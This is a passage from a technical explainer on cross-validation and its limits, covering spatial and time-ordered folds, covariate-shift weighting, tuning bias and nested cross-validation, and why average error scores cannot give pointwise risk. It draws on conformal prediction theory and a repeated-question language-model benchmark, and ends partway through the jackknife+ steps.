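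*Forward-in-time folds* train only on the past. The first might train on months 1 to 12 and predict month 13, and the second might train on months 1 to 13 and predict month 14. If the real forecasts are made three months ahead, each fold also needs to predict three months past the end of its training data. The early folds have less data to train on, which usually makes the average score somewhat pessimistic. If the process that generates the data is changing, even these folds show only how well the procedure would have done so far.

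### The dispute over forest maps

Neighbouring places resemble each other much as recordings of one person do. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues tested how much this matters for maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to measure biomass in about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, and kept the 28,225 most suitable. They trained a random forest on nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

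Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so for nearly every randomly chosen test square, the training set contained nearby squares with similar biomass. Ploton and colleagues therefore also used *blocked folds*, which hold out whole regions. They divided the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across.

| Method | $R^2$ | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
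| Random forest, ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, 44 blocked folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average of the training squares | – | 82 |

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. The model appears to give a useful map when tested with random folds, but to be barely better than predicting the average biomass when tested with blocked folds.

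They then held out one square at a time and deleted all training squares within a chosen radius of it. $R^2$ was 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. A random forest that used only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one with 36 variables. The 36 variables were also enough to predict a square's position to within about 25 km. The model had apparently learned where each square was and what its neighbours looked like, but little about how climate or satellite readings relate to biomass.

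Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is an average over all its squares, including the many close to training data. Blocked folds test only predictions far from the data, so they can make a map look less accurate than it is.

To show this, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error of any predicted map. They drew 500 training samples of 500 squares under each of three sampling designs. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates of the error when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when the squares were clustered. Blocked folds overestimated the error under all three designs, and deleting nearby training squares overestimated it severely.

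They recommend checking a map on a fresh *probability sample*, in which every place has a known, positive chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even when neighbouring places closely resemble each other, because the randomness comes from how the places are chosen. However, it adds the cost of new fieldwork.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ploton and colleagues used inventories that came in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues found in their experiment that random folds overestimated accuracy when the data were clustered. The random-fold figure of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the whole of central Africa. The blocked figure of 0.14 may be too low, since some of the map lies close to an inventory.

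Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose a method that measures how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, and how far each held-out point is from the nearest point in its training set. It chooses folds that make the two distributions of distances as similar as possible. The resulting folds are nearly random when the data are evenly spread and lie further apart when the data are clustered.

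Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment and added two situations, moderately uneven sampling and prediction for an entirely new region. The matched folds gave reliable estimates except in the new region, where all the cross-validation methods, including blocked folds, were too optimistic. Folds can reproduce how far new cases are from the training data, but they cannot include conditions that nobody has sampled. The estimates were more accurate when they left out the parts of the map whose inputs differed too much from anything in the training data.

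### Reweighting for a known change in the inputs

Sometimes the analyst knows how the new cases will differ. For instance, a hospital may have mostly young patients, while the clinic that will use its model has as many old patients as young ones. If patients of the same age have the same distribution of outcomes in both places, statisticians call the change a *covariate shift*. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) corrects for it by weighting the held-out losses.

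Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the densities of the inputs in the data and in future use. The weight of a case is the ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

and the weighted estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(\hat f^{(-\kappa(i))}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

To see why this works, fix one of the fold models and let $r(x)$ be its expected loss at input $x$. This is the same function in both places, because outcomes depend on the input in the same way. The expected weighted loss on a held-out case is

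$$\int w(x)\,r(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,dx=\int r(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx,$$

which is the model's risk on the new cases. The proof places no conditions on the loss or the learning procedure. Only the test cases get new weights, so the result describes models trained on the old population and used on the new one.

Suppose 90 of 100 patients are young, with an average held-out loss of 2, and ten are old, with an average loss of 10. The ordinary estimate is $0.9\times2+0.1\times10=2.8$. In the clinic the two groups will be equally common, so each young patient gets a weight of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and each old patient a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. The weighted estimate is

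$$\frac{90\times0.56\times2+10\times5\times10}{100}=6.$$

This is the average of 2 and 10, as it should be.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because ten patients now carry half the total weight. If the losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted estimate is as noisy as an ordinary average of 36 losses. If only one of the 100 patients were old, that patient would have a weight of 50, and the estimate would be as noisy as an average of four losses. If none were old, no weighting could estimate the loss on old patients.

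A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Analysts mostly use this exponent when fitting models. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. In the example, an exponent of one-half, with the weights rescaled to average 1, would give an estimate of 4.0, which is still too low but as steady as an average of 80 losses.

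Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose the exponent. In each of 1,000 trials, they fitted a straight line to 150 points on a curve, with the new inputs centred at the edge of the old ones. The exponents chosen by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356, while those chosen by the weighted version gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 that perfect choices would have given. Ordinary cross-validation scores are a poor guide under a shift partly because models that do equally well on the old cases can differ widely on the new ones.

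The weights also fail if outcomes at the same input have changed, for example because the clinic uses a different treatment. The analyst usually has to estimate the two densities, which is hard with many inputs. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply as the number of inputs grows. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces this variance with a *control variate*, a correlated quantity whose expected value is known, but a control variate cannot replace cases missing from the data.

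### Why the winning score is too low

Even well-designed folds give optimistic results if the analyst uses them to choose a model and then reports that model's score on the same folds. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* adds that this can happen without a formal search, because a developer who keeps adjusting the settings after seeing the results is also using the test data to choose them.

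Suppose that every candidate model is guessing on a yes-or-no outcome, so that each has a true error rate of 50%. With 100 held-out cases, each estimated error rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For two candidates with independent scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\min(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

The first term averages 50%. The difference $a-b$ has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt2\approx7.1$ points, and its absolute value averages about 0.8 times that, or 5.6 points. The lower of the two scores is therefore 47.2% on average. With more candidates the shortfall grows:

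| Candidates | Average lowest score, 100 cases | Average lowest score, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.8% | 48.4% |

Real candidates are tested on the same cases, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the shortfall is half as large as it would be with independent scores. It also shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. But it can be very large when the dataset is small and the search is large. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, cite an experiment by Rao and colleagues that searched 100,000 classifiers on data with random labels. The selected classifier's leave-one-out error averaged 16.8%, while its true error rate was 50%.

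In these examples the choice does no harm, because all the candidates are equally bad. When the candidates differ, noise can also lead the analyst to pick a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens when people tune *hyperparameters*, the settings of a learning procedure, such as penalty strength or tree depth. They reanalysed tuning runs from seven large studies that had recorded both the validation score and the error on separate test data.

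Tuning could hardly improve on the starting point in 38.5% of runs. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice was at least as good on the test data as every setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10% of them, it was worse than the default or first setting tried. This share varied widely between studies, from almost none in one to more than half in two others.

### Nested cross-validation for tuning

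The remedy for an optimistic score is to repeat the choice inside every fold. This method is also called nested cross-validation, but it has a different purpose from Bates and colleagues' scheme for error bars. It works as follows:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data for every candidate and pick the one with the lowest score. This is the inner loop.
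3. Refit the winner on all the remaining data and measure its loss on the outer fold.
4. Do the same for every other outer fold and average the losses.

To get the final model, the analyst runs the inner loop once more on the whole dataset and refits the selected candidate to it. The outer loop is ordinary cross-validation of a learning procedure that includes tuning. If every candidate predicts at random, so does each selected one, and the outer error rate averages 50% however many candidates there are.

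The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the result describes the whole fitting and selection procedure rather than one setting. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, gives an example with no real signal in which the penalties chosen in three outer folds were 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003. Such a spread suggests that the choice depends mostly on noise.

Every step that uses the data has to happen inside the loop. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists preprocessing, input selection, decision thresholds and the choice between types of model. If an analyst uses the full dataset to pick the 20 most promising of 10,000 measurements, the outer folds have already influenced the selection, and the second loop can't undo that. The guide adds that the second loop also can't fix an unrepresentative sample or outer folds that split up records of the same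 person.

The inner loops of nested cross-validation fit one model for each combination of outer fold, inner fold and setting (*RobustModelMaker*, 2026). With five folds in each loop and 100 settings, that is 2,500 fits, compared with 500 for ordinary tuning.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used this five-by-five design on a much larger search. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions and household income, from surveys of the same families up to age nine. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models on at most 2,121 families, and one full run took 959 hours of computing. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones the elaborate search typically did little better than a simple procedure. With so many candidates and so little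 signal, the lowest inner scores could easily have made the models look more accurate than they were.

Cantrell and colleagues also kept half of their families out of all this work. They plan to run the finished procedure once on that half, which guards against bias from choices they made themselves after seeing earlier results. Nested cross-validation cannot correct for those choices because they were made outside both loops.

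### Adding stability to the selection rule

Nested cross-validation gives a more honest score but leaves the choice of settings unchanged. Cory-Wright and Gómez try to improve the choice as well. Among settings with similar scores, they prefer those whose models change less when a fold is removed. For a setting $\theta$ with cross-validation estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k(\theta)$, they define

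$$\hat\mu(\theta)=\max_{j}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\ell\big(\hat f_\theta^{(-j)}(x_i),y_i\big)-\ell\big(\hat f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\Big|,$$

where $\hat f_\theta$ is the model fitted to all the data and $\hat f_\theta^{(-j)}$ the model fitted without fold $j$. This is the average change in loss for the most influential fold. The rule picks the setting that minimises

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k(\theta)+\lambda\,\hat\mu(\theta).$$

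An outer loop tries several values of the weight $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the lowest outer loss. One of the values is zero, which gives ordinary cross-validation.

For the six points and three folds of the first example, the straight line has an estimate of 0.83 and an instability of 0.43. Predicting the average outcome gives 4.00 and 2.07. The line does better at every $\lambda$. It is also more stable despite its extra coefficient, so a simpler procedure is not always more stable.

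The motivation is a theorem for losses between 0 and an upper limit $B$. With high probability, every candidate's risk is at most its cross-validation estimate, plus a term that increases with $\hat\mu(\theta)$, plus a term that is the same for all candidates. The bound is too loose to guarantee that a model's risk is low. With 500 cases, five folds, 100 candidates and 95% confidence, the common term alone is 22% of $B$. The bound still gives a reason to prefer the more stable of two candidates with equal cross-validation estimates.

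Cory-Wright and Gómez tested the rule on 13 real datasets with two learning procedures, a single decision tree and a regression that uses only a few inputs. They compared the rule with cross-validation averaged over 20 random divisions and with the popular *one-standard-error rule*, which picks the simplest candidate within one standard error of the lowest score.

| | Sparse regression | Decision tree |
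|---|---|---|
| Change in test error with the stability rule | −5.6% | −6.8% |
| Change in test error with repeated cross-validation | −3.1% | +2.7% |
| Change in test error with the one-standard-error rule | +4.6% | +9.7% |
| Ordinary winning score compared with the winner's test error | 12.3% too low | 10.3% too low |
| Outer score of the stability rule compared with its test error | 5.8% too high | 0.2% too high |

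The first three rows are relative to ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The gains were largest on the four datasets with more inputs than cases, at 10.7% for sparse regression and 12.3% for trees. For sparse regression, most of that gain came from one dataset of 120 cases, and repeated cross-validation did equally well on the four datasets. Repetition brought no improvement for trees, so the evidence that stability itself helps is stronger for them.

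The rule can also do harm. For ridge regression with large folds and nearly uncorrelated inputs of similar scale, Cory-Wright and Gómez prove that the rule lowers the expected error when the signal is weak compared with the noise and raises it when the signal is strong. In their simulations, the gains reached about 6% and the losses about 2%. The analyst cannot observe the signal's strength directly, and the outer loop that sets $\lambda$ is noisy. The extra fits also increased the average running time from 35 seconds to about ten minutes for sparse regression, and from 0.16 to 6.8 seconds for trees.

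## Why an average cannot give the error at a particular input

Cross-validation estimates the average error on new cases well if the folds are well chosen and there is no selection bias. But a doctor treating one patient needs the pointwise risk, which is the expected error at that patient's input $x$. The average does not determine this risk. When inputs are so detailed that no two cases match, the data cannot determine it either without further assumptions.

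### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 10%. The *uniform classifier* is wrong 10% of the time at every input, perhaps because a tenth of the outcomes are unpredictable exceptions. The *patchy classifier* is always wrong on a tenth of the inputs and always right on the others, perhaps because it learned the wrong rule for patients over 80. An analyst tests both on 1,000 held-out cases.

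| | Uniform classifier | Patchy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise risk | 10% everywhere | 100% on a tenth of inputs, 0% elsewhere |
| Expected score | 10% | 10% |
| Variance of one held-out loss | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Standard error of the score | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |
| Chance that two independent outcomes at one input give different losses | 18% | 0% |

The standard error is the same because it depends only on the total variance of the losses. If $r(x)$ is the pointwise risk and $R$ its average, the variance of a single loss is

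$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(X)(1-r(X))\big]}_{\text{luck at a given input}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(r(X))}_{\text{differences between inputs}}=R(1-R).$$

The two parts are 0.09 and 0 for the uniform classifier, and 0 and 0.09 for the patchy one. The losses of both classifiers are independent draws that equal 1 with probability 10%, so no calculation that uses only the losses can distinguish the two classifiers. The same is true of cross-validation if the models from all the folds share the pattern.

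The analyst needs more than the losses. They can look at the inputs, since a plot of errors against age would show large errors concentrated among patients over 80. They can also observe a second outcome at the same input, as in the last row of the table. But detailed inputs rarely repeat, because two patients rarely have the same age, weight and blood values.

### What one held-out loss contains

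Cross-validation records one loss at every input in the data, but the single loss at $x_i$ is not a reliable estimate of the risk for a new patient who closely resembles case $i$.

To see what this number contains, let $m(x)$ be the average outcome at $x$, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction at $x$ over all training sets of the size used in the folds. The held-out error is then

$$\hat f^{(-\kappa(i))}(x_i)-y_i=\big[\hat f^{(-\kappa(i))}(x_i)-\bar f(x_i)\big]+\big[\bar f(x_i)-m(x_i)\big]-\big[y_i-m(x_i)\big].$$

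The first bracket is the deviation due to this particular training set, the second is the bias of the procedure at $x_i$, and the third is the noise in this outcome. If we square the sum and average over training sets and outcomes, the cross terms vanish, because the outcome is independent of the training set and the first and third brackets average to zero. This leaves the training-set variance plus the squared bias plus the noise variance, as in the recovery-time example.

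The analyst has only one squared error at $x$ and cannot split it into these parts. In the six-point example, the largest held-out loss was 2.25, at $x=2$. Outcomes may vary a lot there, a straight line may be the wrong shape, or the line fitted without fold B may have been a poor one, but most likely the outcome was unusual.

The doctor wants the pointwise risk of the model in use, which came from just one training set. Even the expected value of this loss can differ from that risk, because it averages over training sets. In the recovery-time example, the average over training sets was 1.5 for patients of type A, but the pointwise risk of the model in use was 2.

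A single loss is also very noisy. The risk for type B was 10, but if recovery times are Gaussian, a randomly chosen type B patient has a smaller loss than a randomly chosen type A patient about 28% of the time. Repeating cross-validation with new folds does not help, because each patient still has only one outcome.

### What subgroup averages can show

The natural remedy is to average the held-out losses over a group of similar patients. This estimates the group's average risk and can reveal a patch that lies mostly inside one group. If the patchy classifier fails on everyone over 80, a breakdown by age shows the problem, but a breakdown by sex shows roughly 10% error for both men and women.

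Small groups allow only weak conclusions about their error rates. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, quotes an exact upper limit on the true error rate of a fixed model tested on $n$ held-out cases. If the model makes $k$ errors, the limit is the largest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer errors. With no errors, the limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 13.9% for a group of 20. Making no errors in 20 cases therefore does not rule out a true error rate above the 10% average.

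| Cases in the group | Upper limit after no errors | Upper limit after 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11.7% |

An analyst needs 299 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%. Vovk, writing about prediction sets, suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

As groups get finer, each soon has too few cases for a reliable estimate of its error rate. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 cases leave fewer than ten per group on average. Searching through many groups also turns up differences that are due to chance. If the analyst divides 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20, the uniform classifier will make no errors in about six groups and have an error rate of 25% or more in about two. Its performance would seem to vary between groups, although its risk is the same everywhere.

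Even a precise average for a group does not give the error for a particular patient in it. If the group's error rate is 10%, the model may always fail for a tenth of the patients and never for the rest.

### Intervals that have to be right at every input

Statisticians have studied how far any method could guarantee accuracy at particular inputs rather than only on average, mostly for prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval has *marginal coverage* if it contains the outcome 95% of the time on average over patients. It has *conditional coverage* if it contains the outcome 95% of the time among patients with any given input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that an interval with marginal coverage might never contain the outcome for patients under 25, as long as it does so often enough for older patients.

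Vovk found a milder case in a collection of 4,601 emails. He built sets of possible labels that should miss the true label 5% of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, the sets missed the true label for 3.6% of the legitimate messages and 9.1% of the spam.

Conformal methods, for example, can achieve marginal coverage without assumptions about the distribution, by using held-out errors to set the width of the interval. No method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without such assumptions. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that an interval with conditional coverage for every possible distribution must be infinitely long at any input whose individual probability is zero, which includes every value of a continuous measurement. Vovk proved a version that also covers classification.

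The proof changes the distribution only in a region that the sample almost certainly misses. Suppose an analyst has data on 1,000 patients and a 95% interval for some numerical outcome, and the region around $x$ is so small that only one patient in a million falls into it. The probability that none of the 1,000 patients does is 99.9%. Now suppose a second distribution is identical to the real one except in this region, where outcomes are spread evenly between minus one million and plus one million.

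Suppose that in the real world the interval at inputs in this region is shorter than 1,000 units for 10% of datasets. In the second world, the analyst nearly always gets data that could equally well have come from the real one, so the interval is still that short for at least 9.9% of datasets. Each of these short intervals contains at most one in 2,000 of the possible outcomes, so the interval misses the outcome for more than 9% of patients in the region, when only 5% is allowed. An interval that is valid in both worlds can therefore be shorter than 1,000 units for only about 5% of datasets. The same argument applies to any other finite length if the outcomes in the second world are spread widely enough.

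When the outcome is yes or no, everyone in the region has the same outcome in the second world. The prediction set must then contain "yes" at least 95% of the time and "no" at least 95% of the time, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. A method that ignores the data and returns every possible outcome 95% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, does about as well.

### The error probability itself

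A prediction interval is different from the pointwise risk. The result closest to the doctor's question is in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020), which considers a confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at a given input. If the outcome is "the classifier is wrong", that probability is the pointwise risk.

Barber requires the interval to contain the true probability 95% of the time on average over inputs, rather than at every input, but this must hold for every possible distribution. Even with this weaker requirement, she proves a lower bound on the interval's average length that does not depend on the sample size. For the uniform classifier, her formula gives a bound of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 held-out cases, the analyst knows the overall error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but an assumption-free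 interval for the error rate at a particular input must still cover at least three-quarters of the possible range on average.

As with the two classifiers, if no input ever occurs twice, the data cannot distinguish a 10% chance of error at every input from certain failure at a tenth of the inputs, scattered among the rest. A valid interval has to allow for the scattered pattern, where the true error probability at each input is either 0 or 1. Even if every interval contains 0, at least half of those at failing inputs must also contain 1 to reach 95% coverage. Since the failing inputs look like all the others, at least half of all intervals must stretch from 0 to 1. Scattered patterns with intermediate error rates account for the remaining 0.25.

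The bound is zero for the patchy classifier, because its error probability is 0 or 1 at every input. Short intervals are possible if the patch has a simple shape that the analyst can learn from the data. Without assumptions, an analyst may be able to show that a model is reliable at some inputs and useless at others, but can never show that its risk is a moderate 10% at every input.

### Asking only for large groups

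Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, in which the interval has to achieve its coverage on every group of patients that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the population, rather than at every input. With $\delta=10\%$, this would still rule out serious failures for any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

A crude way to meet this requirement is to raise the interval's marginal coverage. An interval with 99.5% marginal coverage misses 0.5% of all outcomes. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, the interval misses 5% of that group, so it has at least 95% coverage on every group of 10% or more. In general, the overall miss rate must be $\alpha\delta$ with this method to guarantee a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ on every group that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the population.

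Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better when the inputs are continuous. Let $L_P(q)$ be the shortest average length that someone who knew the distribution $P$ could achieve with marginal coverage $q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}]\;\ge\;\inf_{0\le c\le 1}\;\frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L_P(1-c\,\alpha\,\delta).$$

The factor $c$ allows for methods that sometimes return an empty interval. For Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, these methods bring no advantage, and the minimum is the length of the crude interval:

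| Smallest group | Marginal coverage needed | Length compared with an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 1.43 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1.78 |

Whether this is too wide depends on the use. The interval is far from infinite, but it must be much longer for outcomes with very heavy tails. With a Cauchy distribution, even groups of 10% require intervals ten times as long. The extra length also doesn't show where the model is reliable, because the crude method widens the interval everywhere.

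The words "every group" are demanding because they include groups that no doctor could identify in advance, such as the tenth of patients whose outcomes are most unusual for people with their inputs. If no two patients have the same inputs, then in a list of a billion patients the inputs of the unusual ones define a group. That list could itself be the whole population. The method could not distinguish a sample of a few hundred patients from the list from one drawn from the original population, because the sample would almost never contain the same patient twice. The method therefore has to give 95% coverage for the patients with the most unusual outcomes, which is only possible if the intervals reach far into the tails.

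### Assumptions that make it possible

All these proofs work by changing what happens at inputs the analyst has not seen. An assumption helps if it links those inputs to the ones in the data.

If an input has positive probability, the analyst can eventually collect enough cases with exactly that input to estimate the error there from those cases alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives intervals for the average outcome at each input, and these shrink as the data grow, provided there are finitely many inputs and the outcomes are bounded. A classifier's errors meet the second condition because each loss is 0 or 1.

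Such intervals can shrink even when inputs repeat fairly rarely. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), they can do so only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. Pairs of cases with the same input start to appear at roughly that threshold. A sample of 1,000 cases drawn from 100,000 equally likely inputs should contain about five such pairs, while one drawn from 100 million will almost certainly contain none.

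**Groups fixed in advance.** Barber and colleagues show that the requirement is manageable if it applies only to a limited collection of groups, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. The collection can be infinite if it is simple enough. They measure its complexity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For the collection of all spheres in a space of 20 measurements, this is 21. Useful intervals exist if the VC dimension is small compared with $\delta n/\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of held-out cases. Under a slightly stronger form of the requirement, the bound for "every group" applies again once the VC dimension reaches $2n+2$. The guarantee still concerns group averages, so it helps a patient only if the group's other members are similar to that patient in the ways that matter.

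If the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with the input, nearby cases are almost as informative as repeated observations of the same input. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and build a separate interval in each. Their intervals always have the stated coverage on average within each cell. Under smoothness conditions, the coverage also becomes correct at every input as the sample grows and the cells shrink.

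The price is a large amount of data when there are many inputs. For a similar method, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a coverage error at a fixed input of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{s/(2s+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $s$ measures the smoothness. With $s=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many cases. That is 8 times as many with one input, 128 times with five and 4,096 times with ten.

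**A parametric form.** The strongest assumption gives the strongest result. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, use the textbook interval for least squares as an example. If a linear model with Gaussian noise of constant variance is true, the interval

$$x^\top\hat\theta\;\pm\;t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+x^\top(\mathbf X^\top \mathbf X)^{-1}x}$$

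has exactly the stated coverage at every $x$, for any sample size that allows a fit. Here $\mathbf X$ is the table of training inputs, $\hat\sigma$ the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and $t$ a quantile of Student's distribution. For the six points of the earlier example, $\hat\sigma=0.82$ and $t=2.78$, which gives these 95% intervals:

| $x$ | Prediction | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.33 | ± 2.47 |
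| 6 | 6.62 | ± 2.82 |
| 10 | 10.28 | ± 4.32 |

The cross-validation estimate was 0.83 for the whole procedure, but the intervals widen away from the centre of the data, and there is one for $x=10$, far beyond the last observation. The information about particular inputs all comes from the assumption that the line continues and the noise stays the same.

Lei and Wasserman give an example in which part of the assumption fails. They predicted the fuel consumption of about 400 cars from horsepower with a linear model, after transforming the outcome to make the relationship roughly straight. The noise was not constant, so the 90% intervals were too wide for cars with little horsepower and too narrow for powerful ones. Checking only the overall coverage would not have revealed this, because it was about right.

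### A benchmark that repeats its questions

Benchmarks for language models are hold-out tests in which the model is fixed, the questions should be new to it, and the headline score is an average. One advantage over medical data is that the tester can ask the same question again. The correct answer stays the same, but the reply may change because the model usually picks its words partly at random. The pointwise risk at a question is then the probability of a wrong reply, which the tester can estimate by asking the question many times.

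Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model tried every version six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions in a family right on four tries out of four. This averaged 86% for the same five models.

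Some of the drop occurs because one error in 16 tries fails the whole family. If errors were equally likely on every try, 97% accuracy would mean that about 60% of families passed. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on certain questions.

Two of the models, run at a low setting for reasoning effort, had error rates of about 9%, close to those of the uniform and patchy classifiers. The table compares them with what each pattern would produce at that error rate:

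| | One try correct | All four tries correct | At least one of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | 91% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort | 90.9% | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low effort | 91.0% | 87.7% | 93.7% |
| Patchy errors | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The margins of error for four correct tries are three to four points, so the two models may not really differ, but both lie between the extremes. Kelly and colleagues found a similar mixture across all 18 models. On average, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Asking again can partly protect a user against the second kind of failure, but not the first.

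The families also show that a model's result on one question may be a poor guide to its result on a similar one. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 replies to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong replies to the other three versions combined. Human reviewers had judged that all four versions required the same reasoning. An analyst who assumed that the risk of failure changes smoothly between questions that look alike to people would have been badly wrong here.

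These failure rates do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that a panel of earlier models had failed at least once. Six tries are also too few to estimate the failure rate on any one question precisely. Even if all six replies are correct, the upper limit for the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 39%.

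## Methods that estimate reliability for each input

The held-out errors from cross-validation can also give a range for a new outcome. The simplest range extends a high quantile of those errors on either side of the final model's prediction. It is equally wide for every input, so a doctor can't use it to see which patients are hard to predict. More elaborate methods let the width vary, but without further assumptions they guarantee coverage only on average, over all inputs or over groups of them.

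### The same margin for every input

Let $R_i$ be the absolute held-out error of case $i$, and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is

$$\hat f(x)\pm\hat q.$$

In the example with six points and three folds, the errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. For an 80% interval, $0.8\times7=5.6$ rounds up to 6, so the margin is the sixth smallest error, 1.5. The final line predicts 4.33 at $x=3.5$ and 10.28 at $x=10$. Although $x=10$ is far beyond the data, the margin is 1.5 at both inputs, because sorting the errors discards the inputs where they occurred.

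A version of this interval that uses a single hold-out set has guaranteed coverage. In *split conformal prediction*, the analyst fits a model to one part of the data, computes its errors on the other part (the *calibration set*), and keeps that model. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha=10\%$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. A new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so at least 90% of the time it is no larger than $\hat q$. This holds for any model and any distribution if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The interval still has the same width at every input, which *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) describes as an implicit assumption that the errors have the same spread at every input.

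The ranking argument fails for errors from cross-validation. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that, in leave-one-out, the final model has trained on one more case than the models that produced the errors, so its error on a new case is not quite comparable with theirs. This is usually harmless, but in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues construct a procedure whose models are always less accurate with $n$ training cases than with $n-1$, and for which the interval never contains the outcome.

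### Jackknife+ and CV+

Barber and colleagues repair the interval by using the fold models' own predictions at the new input. The analyst therefore has to keep these models instead of discarding them. The steps are:

1. For each case $i$, take the model that was fitted without its fold and compute that model's prediction at the new input $x$.
2. Subtract the held-out error $R_i$ from this prediction, and also add it.
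3. Use the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of the $n$ differences as the lower end of the interval, rounding down.
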